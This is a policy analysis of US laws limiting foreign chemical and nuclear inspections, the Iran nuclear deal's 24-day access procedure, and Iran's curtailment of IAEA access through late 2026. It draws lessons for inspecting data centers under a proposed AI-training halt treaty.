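The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but in October 1998, eighteen months after the United States joined, Congress gave the president the power to refuse one. American law matters a great deal for a halt treaty because most leading AI companies operate under it. Congress has written two sets of rules for foreign inspectors on American soil, one for chemical plants in 1998 and one for nuclear sites in 2006, and a law on inspecting data centers would probably start from those rules.

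### The price of the chemical treaty

The Senate approved the chemical convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so eight changed votes would have defeated it. The day before the vote, the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) reported that opinion seemed to have turned against the convention. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) wrote that senators and his administration had spent months preparing the resolution of approval, which carried 28 conditions. A committee in the previous Congress had proposed seven conditions and 11 declarations.

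Some of the best-known American limits come from those conditions, and others appear only in the law that Congress passed the next year to carry out the convention. The table compares the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) with that law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*:

| Limit | Senate conditions, April 1997 | Law of October 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| President may refuse an inspection | Not included | Any facility, if he determines that a visit "may pose a threat" to national security interests |
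| Samples | None may go to a laboratory abroad | The same |
| Routine inspection, owner refuses | Administrative warrant | The same, with a list of what the government must show |
| Challenge inspection, owner refuses | Criminal warrant, on probable cause | The same |
| Notice to the owner | Not included | In writing; for routine visits, within six hours of the OPCW's own notice or as soon as possible afterward |
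| Leaked business secrets | Withhold half the US dues if the leaker keeps immunity | Owners may sue the US government, which must punish the leaker |

The president can veto both routine and challenge inspections, at private plants as well as military bases, and needs to find only that a visit might be a threat. The convention does not allow members to attach reservations to its articles, but a domestic law like this one has much the same effect as a reservation.

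The rule on samples is narrower, but a government that accused the United States of a violation would still have to accept an analysis done on American soil, and the plant's owner would decide who took the sample.

Senators were much keener on inspecting other countries. Another of their conditions tells the president to seek a challenge inspection "on an urgent basis" if he finds persuasive information that another member's violation threatens American security. Yet no request followed when the United States accused Iran of a violation in 2003. The condition leaves the president some discretion, since he makes the finding himself and may hold back a request to protect intelligence sources.

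### Private property and foreign inspectors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search private premises without the owner's consent. A president cannot give up this protection in a treaty. The Senate made this explicit in a condition stating that nothing in the convention requires action the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".

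Congress therefore required officials to ask the owner's permission first. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government may then go to a judge. What the government must prove depends on how the inspectors chose the site.

For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough, the kind a city might use for fire inspections. The government needs a fair general rule for choosing sites, but it doesn't need to suspect the owner. At plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals, for example, it must show that the OPCW picked the site at random, that the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that year, and that the visit won't take the national total above 20. If the application meets the requirements, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

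A challenge inspection singles out one owner, so the government needs a criminal warrant. To get one, it must describe what inspectors will search and show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has broken the law. If Russia accused a chemical company in Ohio, American officials would have to persuade an American judge that Russia was probably right. They might not try very hard, and they would depend partly on evidence that Russia might not want to reveal.

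Willfully blocking an inspection is illegal once the government has authorized it, but the owner also gets considerable protection. Inspectors may not look at research, personnel, pricing or patent data unless the convention requires it. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies almost every team, while staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not take part, presumably so that companies don't have to fear fines for unrelated problems. The president can also reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision.

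If an inspector steals a trade secret, the owner can sue the US government, which has waived its usual immunity. Once the owner makes a plausible case that an inspector took or revealed the secret, the government has to disprove it. The government must try to recover any money it pays, and it must impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years. If an inspector's leak has cost an American company money, the inspector and the inspector's spouse and minor children also cannot get US visas. The U.S. Code bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right related to chemical inspections in order to get a federal contract or benefit.

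Companies have rarely used their right to refuse. Inspectors had visited American chemical companies hundreds of times by 2004, and only one operator had withheld consent, according to Hirsch's *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (2004).

### A nuclear protocol with an exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept nuclear inspections. The United States volunteered for some under an agreement that took effect in 1980, to show other industrial countries that accepting inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The offer imposed little burden. Hirsch counts more than 250 American facilities open to the IAEA but only 18 inspections by 2004. From 1993 on, every inspection took place at Washington's request.

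The American Additional Protocol builds on that offer. It contains the whole model text and adds a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from any places or information associated with them. Negotiators had deliberately kept the term "national security" out of the model text.

The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, reprints an April 2002 letter in which the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, told the IAEA that his government would make "full and repeated use" of its rights to limit access and did not have to justify doing so to anyone. The IAEA did not reply. Within the government, the department whose secrets are at stake decides whether to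 use the exclusion. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons complex, assured senators that this was "not a national inconvenience exemption", but outsiders cannot check whether officials use it merely to avoid inconvenience.

Congress tightened the limits further in 2006. The U.S. Code bars the government from declaring current or former Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance, and from letting the IAEA inspect them. Inspectors may take environmental samples only if the president first reports to Congress that sampling is necessary to help the IAEA find hidden nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. The president may not justify sampling on the grounds that it sets "a good example of cooperation."

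For private sites, the government must give the owner written notice "as soon as possible" after the IAEA asks for access. Section 8122 of the U.S. Code requires the notice to state the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the site, what inspectors will do there, when they will come and who they are. Here too, inspectors may not access research data unless the protocol requires it.

The warrant rules are less strict than those for chemical challenge inspections. An administrative warrant is always enough, and the government can get one either by showing probable cause or by following a general plan with "specific neutral criteria". For visits at two hours' notice or less, the U.S. Code lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. If inspectors cannot get access to a place, the Commerce Department's BIS, which handles these requests for private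 companies, may ask a neighbor to let them in instead.

The protocol took more than ten years to come into force, and the Senate was responsible for less than two of them:

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | June 1998 | |
| President sends it to the Senate | May 2002 | 3 years 11 months |
| Senate approves it | March 2004 | 1 year 10 months |
| Congress and the president enact the law to carry it out | December 2006 | 2 years 9 months |
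| Entry into force | January 2009 | 2 years 1 month |

The committee voted 19 to 0 for approval, and no senator dissented on the floor. President George W. Bush then waited for the law on searches and reporting. Officials also had to write regulations and study what inspectors might learn at each sensitive site. They had done ten such studies in 1999 and 2000, but the assumptions behind them were out of date by 2004.

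### Were the limits worth it?

Supporters of the limits can argue that an inspection treaty with exceptions is better than none. That argument is convincing for the chemical treaty's rules on samples and warrants, which were part of the bargain behind the 74 Senate votes. Congress could hardly have avoided requiring warrants, because the Constitution would have applied even without those rules.

The argument is much weaker for the president's veto, the most damaging limit. The veto was not among the 28 conditions, and Congress created it after the Senate had approved the convention and the United States had joined, so ratification cannot have depended on it. At most, the veto helped the 1998 law pass Congress.

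The main objection to all these limits is that other governments can copy them. If each of the convention's 193 members let its leader refuse inspections on national security grounds, the right to a challenge inspection would mean very little. The Senate attached conditions to the nuclear protocol that bound only the president, and Hirsch argues that formal reservations would have set a precedent for countries such as Iran. Brill's letter also relied on the special status of the five recognized nuclear powers. Countries outside that group have no such exclusion. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) explains that their agreements let the IAEA into military sites.

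### China and Russia conceded less

The United States still accepted more nuclear inspection than China or Russia. The Chinese and Russian protocols allow no inspectors and only require information about nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*. That helps explain why China could bring its protocol into force almost seven years before the United States did. Britain and France accepted visits without a national security exemption, but only for activities linked to a country without nuclear weapons.

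On paper, China and Russia conceded far more in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they accepted challenge inspections on the same terms as every other member. The American veto is at least written in a published law, while a government with firmer control over its courts and companies could obstruct inspectors without passing a law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the more encouraging precedent for an AI treaty, because all five nuclear powers were giving up the same weapons and accepted one text instead of each choosing its own terms.

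### What this means for data centers

Routine inspections of private data centers look legally manageable. Most owners would probably consent, as chemical companies have, and the government could get administrative warrants to inspect the rest if the treaty chose sites by a neutral rule, such as inspecting every declared cluster or a random sample. Licensing data centers would also help. Hirsch points out that access to places with nuclear material is the least likely to conflict with domestic law, because governments already regulate those places closely.

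Several clauses in the older laws would cause trouble if Congress copied them:

- The default exclusion of research data would protect training code and experiment logs, which inspectors would need to see or at least test.
- A ban on sending samples abroad might be tolerable if the original data stayed in a sealed room at the site, as in Cankaya's design. But a broad ban could also stop the hashes from leaving, and the design depends on them.
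- The rule against making anyone waive constitutional rights could prevent the government from requiring consent to inspections in exchange for a license or a cloud contract.
- The nuclear law's civil fine for obstruction is at most $25,000 a day, less than the price of one H100. (The bill before Congress in 2004 also provided for up to five years in prison.)

Undeclared sites are harder to inspect. Suppose China suspected that a company had hidden 2,000 H100s in a Nevada warehouse. Under rules like those of 1998, the owner would receive a written notice giving China's reasons and could refuse entry. The owner could then erase the logs while officials sought a warrant. Hirsch thought even an administrative warrant might be difficult to get within 24 hours.

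Congress could reduce this problem by making it a crime to own an undeclared cluster. The judge would then only need good reason to believe that the chips were in the warehouse, which power bills or shipping records might supply, so erased logs would matter much less. Scher and colleagues' idea of checking every site with unusually high power use might also count as a neutral plan, which would not require suspicion of anyone.

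Military work is the most serious obstacle. Excluding it from inspection did little harm in the nuclear case because the United States may legally have nuclear weapons. The Senate committee remarked that this left little for the IAEA to discover there. A halt treaty would forbid the United States to train more powerful AI, so the same exclusion would keep inspectors out of the places where the government could break the ban.

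A national security exclusion could also cover much more than military bases. The nuclear exclusion covers places "associated with" national security activities, and Brill warned that it might apply to parts of the civilian nuclear program. Under the same wording, a single contract to run a model for the Pentagon might put a commercial data center off limits. Scher and colleagues' draft would give inspectors less access to military sites but would not exempt those sites. To preserve even that limited access, the treaty would have to prevent governments from using any national security clause to withhold chip counts and total computing, and allow them to hide only what the permitted work was about.

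## The 24-day access procedure in the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran agreed to a procedure that let other governments vote on how it must satisfy IAEA inspectors about a suspected site. Iran was supposed to comply within 24 days of the agency's request, and military sites were not exempt. The procedure was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union in which Iran limited its nuclear program and accepted extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief.

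### The missing deadline

Under the Additional Protocol, a state that can't give access to a suspected site must try to satisfy the agency by other means "without delay". But the protocol sets no deadline for resolving the dispute if the agency is not satisfied, according to *Inspections and Monitoring*, part of a guide to the deal from Harvard University's Belfer Center. Special inspections have no deadline either.

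Iran had already benefited from slow access. In 2003, it had more than six months to clean the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge workshop, after outsiders publicly identified the site and before inspectors took samples. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the agency's inspections department, proposed that the UN Security Council agree in advance to make any state found in breach of its safeguards agreement temporarily accept much wider access. The Council never adopted such a rule, and in 2015 the negotiators wrote an access timetable that applied only to Iran.

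### How the clock ran

Only the IAEA could start the procedure. A government with suspicions had to persuade the agency to act, as INSS, an Israeli research institute, noted. The grounds were a concern about undeclared nuclear material or activities, or about work that broke the deal, at a place Iran had not declared. Section Q of Annex I, reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), sets the deadlines up to day 24. The later ones come from the general rules on disputes in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015):

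| Latest day | What happens |
|---|---|
| No limit | The IAEA explains its concern, and Iran answers |
| 0 | If the answer does not satisfy the agency, it requests access in writing, with reasons |
| 14 | Iran and the agency agree on access or on another way to settle the matter |
| 21 | If they fail, the deal's Joint Commission advises what Iran must do, by consensus or by five of eight votes |
| 24 | Iran does it |
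| 39 | If Iran does not, any other party can complain, and the Joint Commission has 15 days to resolve the dispute |
| 54 | Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both have another 15 days |
| 59 | The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion |
| 89 | UN sanctions return unless the Security Council has voted to keep them lifted |

The 24-day period therefore began only after Iran had answered the agency's questions, and it could delay answering. Iran would also learn from the questions which site to clean.

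The procedure also did not guarantee that inspectors would be inside the building by day 24. Iran could propose other ways to settle the agency's concern, and the commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means", which might not include a visit. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* objected that the April 2015 outline of the deal had plainly required Iran "to grant access". *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, called the commission's decision binding. That seems right, since Iran promised to carry out whatever means the commission chose, but those means could still be weak.

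Each of the deal's eight parties, including Iran, had one vote on the commission. The United States and its European partners held exactly the five votes needed, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China if all five agreed. Iran could vote on its own case but, unlike the United States or China under Scher and colleagues' draft for AI, could not veto the result. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans had four votes and, on the deal's wording, would have needed Russia or China to reach five.

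Section Q also barred requests aimed at "interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". This restricted the purpose of requests but did not exempt any site. Iran nonetheless said publicly that its military sites were closed to inspectors.

### If Iran still refused

A state that defies inspectors can usually hope that a friendly permanent member of the Security Council will veto any sanctions. Goldschmidt considered this hope one of the greatest obstacles to deterring violations. Under the Iran deal, once a party had complained to the Council, the Council would instead vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. A veto by the United States, Britain or France would bring back the old sanctions, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

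Britain, France and Germany invoked this mechanism in August 2025 in response to Iran's violations of the deal, and the requirements of the earlier UN resolutions took effect again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The reversed veto therefore worked, but nobody has used it to punish a refused inspection.

An AI treaty could copy the idea without involving the Security Council. For example, the United States and China could agree in advance that a state that kept inspectors out for two days would lose permission for new training runs and chip transfers until both governments voted to restore it. The accused state could not veto the penalty, because imposing it would not require a vote.

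The penalty in the Iranian version was too large for most offenses. William Tobey, a former US nuclear official, counted 85 days before sanctions could return, slightly fewer than the sum of the deadlines. According to The Tower, he suggested that Iran might give in around day 70 and invite the inspectors to visit. The other governments would then have to accept a very late visit or wreck the deal, and he implied that they would accept. Iran had also stated that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Punishing it over one locked building could therefore have ended inspectors' access to all the others.

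### Could Iran clean a site in time?

Critics of the deal said that 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. Defenders replied that uranium is very hard to clean up and that intelligence agencies would be watching the site. The defenders' argument applies to enrichment plants. *Inspections and Monitoring* explains that Iran could not dismantle or hide such a plant in 24 days, and that the IAEA could wait to ask about it until Iran had built too much to conceal. But Iran might well be able to clear out a small workshop where engineers tested explosives or centrifuge parts without nuclear material, so the critics' argument applies there.

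Inspectors have sampled five suspected sites after cleaning or demolition work, so there is some evidence to test these claims:

| Site | What happened there first | When inspectors took samples | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric Company | More than six months in which to clean up | 2003 | Enriched uranium |
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran bulldozed it, then added a garden and a playground | 2004 | Nothing |
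| Turquzabad | Scraping and landscaping from November 2018 | February 2019 | Processed uranium, some of it enriched |
| Varamin | Demolition of most buildings in 2004 | 2020 | Processed uranium |
| "Marivan" | Cleaning of part of the site from July 2019 | 2020 | Processed uranium |

Iran had far longer than 24 days at all five sites, but inspectors still found uranium at four of them, which strongly supports the defenders' claim about traces.

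Lavisan-Shian is harder to explain. *Inspections and Monitoring* treats it as an example of research that may have involved no nuclear material and so left none to find. But the IAEA later found indications that a disc of uranium metal had been there in 2002 or 2003 and that someone had drilled it. The IAEA (2025) recalled that by then it thought the site had been so thoroughly cleaned and leveled that another visit would be pointless. If the disc was there, Iran did manage to remove the traces, but it did so with bulldozers, which are easy to see from above.

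The critics were right that delay hinders inspectors even when traces survive. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had just moved 15 kilograms of radioactive material out of Turquzabad, according to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) by FDD, an American think tank critical of the deal. Inspectors arrived about five months later and found particles but not the material that had left them. In May 2021, the agency still did not know where the uranium from Turquzabad, Varamin and "Marivan" had gone, and Iran had not explained how it got to those sites (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021)).

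Commercial satellite images showed the agency that someone was scraping the ground at Turquzabad. This made the site look more suspicious, but the images could not stop the work. Neither dust samples nor satellite images would help much at a data center, where an operator can erase logs indoors and about 490 H100s could finish a banned training run in 24 days.

### The eight-month dispute of 2020

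The IAEA asked Iran about Varamin and "Marivan" in August 2019 and got no answers. On 26 and 27 January 2020, it requested access to both places to take samples. Iran refused immediately, according to the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), and wrote the next day that it would not recognize "any allegation on past activities".

Iran's argument had some basis, because it had answered a list of questions about its earlier weapons work as part of the 2015 deal, and the IAEA's Board had then closed its consideration of the subject. But the Board had not given up the agency's right to ask where undeclared uranium was now. Iran also objected to the source of the suspicions. Kamalvandi (2020), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, called it fake information from an Israeli spying operation. Israel had stolen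 a large nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, but FDD reports that American and British intelligence officials judged the files genuine.

By June, Iran said it was willing to help once the agency cleared up some "legal ambiguities". It asked the agency not to call its position on such a "non-urgent issue" a denial. The Board called for prompt access on 19 June. In late August, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, went to Tehran and reached an agreement.

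In their joint statement, the IAEA (2020) and Iran described the access as voluntary and said that the agency, on the information it then had, had no further requests to visit undeclared places. The second point looks like a concession to get the inspectors in, although the agency may have had no other site in mind. IRNA's *IAEA confirms visiting second location in Iran* (2020) reported that inspectors reached the second location in the last week of September. That was eight months after the request, about ten times the 24 days that section Q allowed.

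The agency had not used section Q, although it covered undeclared material at undeclared places and was the faster route. It told Iran that its requests came under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol and were unrelated to its work on the deal. Iran was already claiming that the deal had settled these questions, and a request under the deal would have encouraged it to press that claim. Without the United States, the Europeans were also one vote short of a majority on the commission. Time seemed less pressing too because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement*, the suspected work dated from before 2003 and was not continuing.

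There is no public record of anyone formally using the 24-day procedure. In 2017, Arab News' *US demands Iran's 'undeclared nuclear sites' to be inspected* reported that it was still untested, and an agency official said the IAEA had had "no reason to ask" for access to a military site. The 2019 visit to Turquzabad used complementary access under the Additional Protocol instead. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it was ending "Access pursuant to provisions of the JCPOA", along with the deal's other monitoring measures (UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021)). The procedure may have encouraged Iran to settle some questions early, but nobody can tell whether it would have got inspectors into a site within 24 days if Iran had refused them entry.

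### What Iran accepted, and what it got

The procedure was a fallback for suspected secret sites. Most of the deal's monitoring fell on places and equipment that Iran had declared, and it covered the main steps from uranium ore to enriched uranium:

- For 25 years, the IAEA could track all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought.
- For 20 years, it could count the rotor tubes and bellows that go into centrifuges and continuously watch the machines that make them.
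- For 15 years, inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked, and monitor the centrifuges that Iran had put into storage.
- For at least 15 years, the agency could use instruments that continuously measured how far Iran was enriching uranium, and seals that reported electronically if anyone broke them. The data went to inspectors' offices at the nuclear sites, not directly to Vienna.

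Iran also agreed to approve between 130 and 150 inspectors and give them long-term visas and offices. It would generally accept inspectors from countries that had diplomatic relations with it, which excluded Americans.

As a result, Iran could not secretly enrich uranium for a bomb just by hiding one enrichment plant. It would also have needed hidden supplies of uranium and centrifuges, and another hidden plant to turn the uranium into gas. Inspectors could track AI chips in the same way, starting at the factory. In both cases, though, the first inventory might be incomplete. The IAEA might have been unable to confirm that Iran had declared all its existing centrifuges, and an AI agency would have the same doubt about smuggled chips.

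This monitoring and work under the Additional Protocol in Iran together cost the IAEA only about €9.2 million a year, little more than the price of 300 H100 chips.

In return, Iran got sanctions relief on 16 January 2016, as soon as the IAEA had verified its first steps. The Security Council ended the requirements of its earlier resolutions on the nuclear program. The European Union lifted its restrictions on Iranian oil, bank transfers and insurance. The United States stopped applying many sanctions on Iran's banks, oil sales, shipping and car industry, and agreed to allow sales of passenger aircraft and imports of Iranian carpets and food.

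The parties planned a second exchange after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA drew its broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The United States and the European Union would move to end more sanctions, and Iran would seek to ratify the Additional Protocol, which it was applying only provisionally. Until ratification, Iran could stop applying the protocol without withdrawing from a ratified agreement.

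The deal's text describes Iran's measures as voluntary and says they set no precedent for other states. Iran accepted them in return for sanctions relief, an incentive that an AI treaty would struggle to match for the United States or China, since neither is under sanctions as heavy as those Iran escaped. The US administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions on Iran, but Congress had not written that promise into law, and a new president could break it. The inspectors' extra access therefore depended on US sanctions decisions that the IAEA did not control.

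## How Iran withdrew inspectors' access

On 8 May 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran deal. Iran kept carrying out its side for another year and then dropped its commitments step by step, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors who could once enter its enrichment plants every day now make occasional visits to one power station. They lost their access in stages:

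| When | What inspectors lost | Legal basis of that access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol, centrifuge workshops, uranium ore concentrate, early plans for new plants | Mostly the deal, under which Iran applied the protocol provisionally |
| June 2022 | Cameras and other equipment installed for the deal | The deal |
| September 2023 | Several of their most experienced colleagues | The safeguards agreement, though it lets a state reject individual inspectors |
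| June 2025 | Every site at first, and the bombed ones ever since | The safeguards agreement |
| February 2026 | Everything except the Bushehr power station | The safeguards agreement |

### Recordings that nobody outside Iran could see

Iran's parliament ordered the February 2021 cuts to inspectors' access after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to a later update to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Most of the cuts were probably lawful, because Iran had never ratified the Additional Protocol and the nuclear deal called its own measures voluntary. But Iran also stopped following a rule it had accepted in 2003, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA insists that Iran could not drop this rule on its own, and no other state with significant nuclear activities and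 a comprehensive safeguards agreement has done so.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, flew to Tehran that month and negotiated a stopgap. Cameras and other devices would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and the agency could not view them. Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and would otherwise erase them. The two sides extended the arrangement, but the sanctions stayed and the agency did not get the recordings. In June 2022, after the agency's Board criticized Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed all the equipment installed for the deal.

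The stopgap was flawed because the government under inspection kept the only copy. Cankaya's design for data centers avoids part of this problem, because inspectors would already hold the hashes of any record that the operator later erased or changed.

In September 2023, Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors. Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The IAEA still had 122 inspectors approved for Iran two years later, so the ban reduced its expertise more than its number of inspectors.

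Ordinary safeguards inspections continued throughout. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant the next day.

### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of what has happened to an item or a stock since inspectors last checked it. After inspectors measure the uranium in a container and seal it, they can rely on that measurement months later if the seal is intact, but have to measure again if it is broken.

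Measuring again works well for one container but poorly for a factory that nobody has watched, because the current stock equals the last count plus whatever the country has made since, minus whatever it has used or scrapped. Suppose inspectors counted 10,000 centrifuge rotors before they lost access, and Iran shows them 14,000 when they return. They can confirm the 14,000, but they can't tell whether Iran made 4,000 in the meantime or made 5,000 and hid 1,000 in a tunnel. Factory records might help, but Iran wrote them, so they could be false.

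Two weeks before the first strikes, the IAEA (2025) had already concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, so the strikes did not cause that gap.

The bombing did cause the gap in knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, but that gap may be easier to repair. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the 90% usually associated with weapons. It had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material. If inspectors found all the containers intact, they could account for nearly all the uranium. But some containers may have burst. If 45 kilograms of the 60% material were missing, Iran could say it was under the rubble, and inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise. That is roughly enough for one bomb, based on Grossi's estimate that the whole 60% stock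 could supply as many as ten.

After a break in monitoring, inspectors could count AI chips again, as they could with uranium. But as with the unwatched factory, they could not reconstruct what the chips had done in the meantime, even if the cameras were restored. A treaty would need to set a consequence for the gap itself, such as requiring the operator to switch the chips off whenever monitoring stopped. The shutdown clause in Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to this, but it is subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

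### The June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day and they never went. Under the early-notice rule, Iran should have told the agency about the plant when it decided to build it.

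Israel's attacks continued until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The two countries hit an unfinished reactor and seven declared plants that held nuclear material. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved. Both positions make sense, but they are hard to reconcile, because a government whose declared sites have just been bombed has a strong reason not to declare where it moves its material.

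Parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed the law a week later. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The law let Iran's Supreme National Security Council decide when inspections could resume. According to UN News (2025), Grossi replied that a domestic law did not change Iran's treaty obligations.

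### Failed attempts to restore access

Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Iran promised to report on the bombed sites and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", and the two sides set out procedures for inspections. Less than three weeks later, the UN sanctions returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Iran had said it would suspend the Cairo agreement in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution demanding regular reports on the country's uranium.

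Inspectors still got some access. According to the IAEA, they had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities by mid-November. By late February 2026, they had visited all of them at least once, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction. Iran was evidently willing to treat the undamaged sites separately from the bombed ones, and a patient negotiator might have built on that.

Iran kept the bombed sites closed to inspectors. In early February, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. When the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran replied the same day that they had been illegally attacked and that normal inspections were "untenable".

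Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the parties planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. Satellite pictures from March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors next worked in Iran at Bushehr, from 1 to 3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

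Later that month, Grossi said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). US Vice President JD Vance called the expected return of inspectors "a major milestone". The next day, Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let them into the bombed sites (Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*, 2026).

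The Board then reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against, so action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council also had less left to threaten Iran with, because the earlier UN sanctions had returned a year before.

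### The position at the end of November 2026

Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and Bushehr is the only facility they have inspected since the second war began. They last visited it from 12 to 15 September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The article describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since the 2025 strikes, but the agency's reports list visits to other undamaged sites between those strikes and the second war.

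The agency aims to check uranium enriched to 60% every month, but it has not verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms for more than 17 months. It also does not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the Isfahan tunnel complex. If so, the plant and some of the unverified uranium could be behind the same entrances.

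Iran has added conditions over time. In August, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded a protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 29 November, he said the agency must first condemn the strikes, according to Benari's *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (2026). Iran wants something more explicit than Grossi's statement to the Board on the first day of the 2025 attacks, when he said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and recalled resolutions that call armed attacks on peaceful ones a violation of international law.

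### Can a state refuse inspectors after an attack?

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA made the fullest case for refusing inspections in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025). He pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors. He argued that the bombed sites were probably contaminated and were unsafe even for Iranian technicians, and that the attackers were threatening to return. He said these conditions made normal inspections "legally impossible and materially impracticable". He also said that nobody had ever attacked safeguarded plants containing nuclear material in this way.

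Iraq is a closer precedent than he acknowledged. The American-led coalition bombed the declared reactors at Tuwaitha in early 1991, and inspectors returned that May, although they had the backing of a ceasefire resolution. The traffic at the Isfahan tunnels also suggests that somebody considered at least that site safe enough to work at.

Iran's fear that inspection data will be misused is harder to dismiss. In November 2026, it complained to the agency that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or exploit inspection data. The agency is now asking where the surviving uranium is. If an honest answer leaked, it could show an attacker where to strike, and the United States has bombed Iran twice since June 2025. An attacker hardly needed the agency's files to find Natanz and Fordow, which had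 been public knowledge for years.

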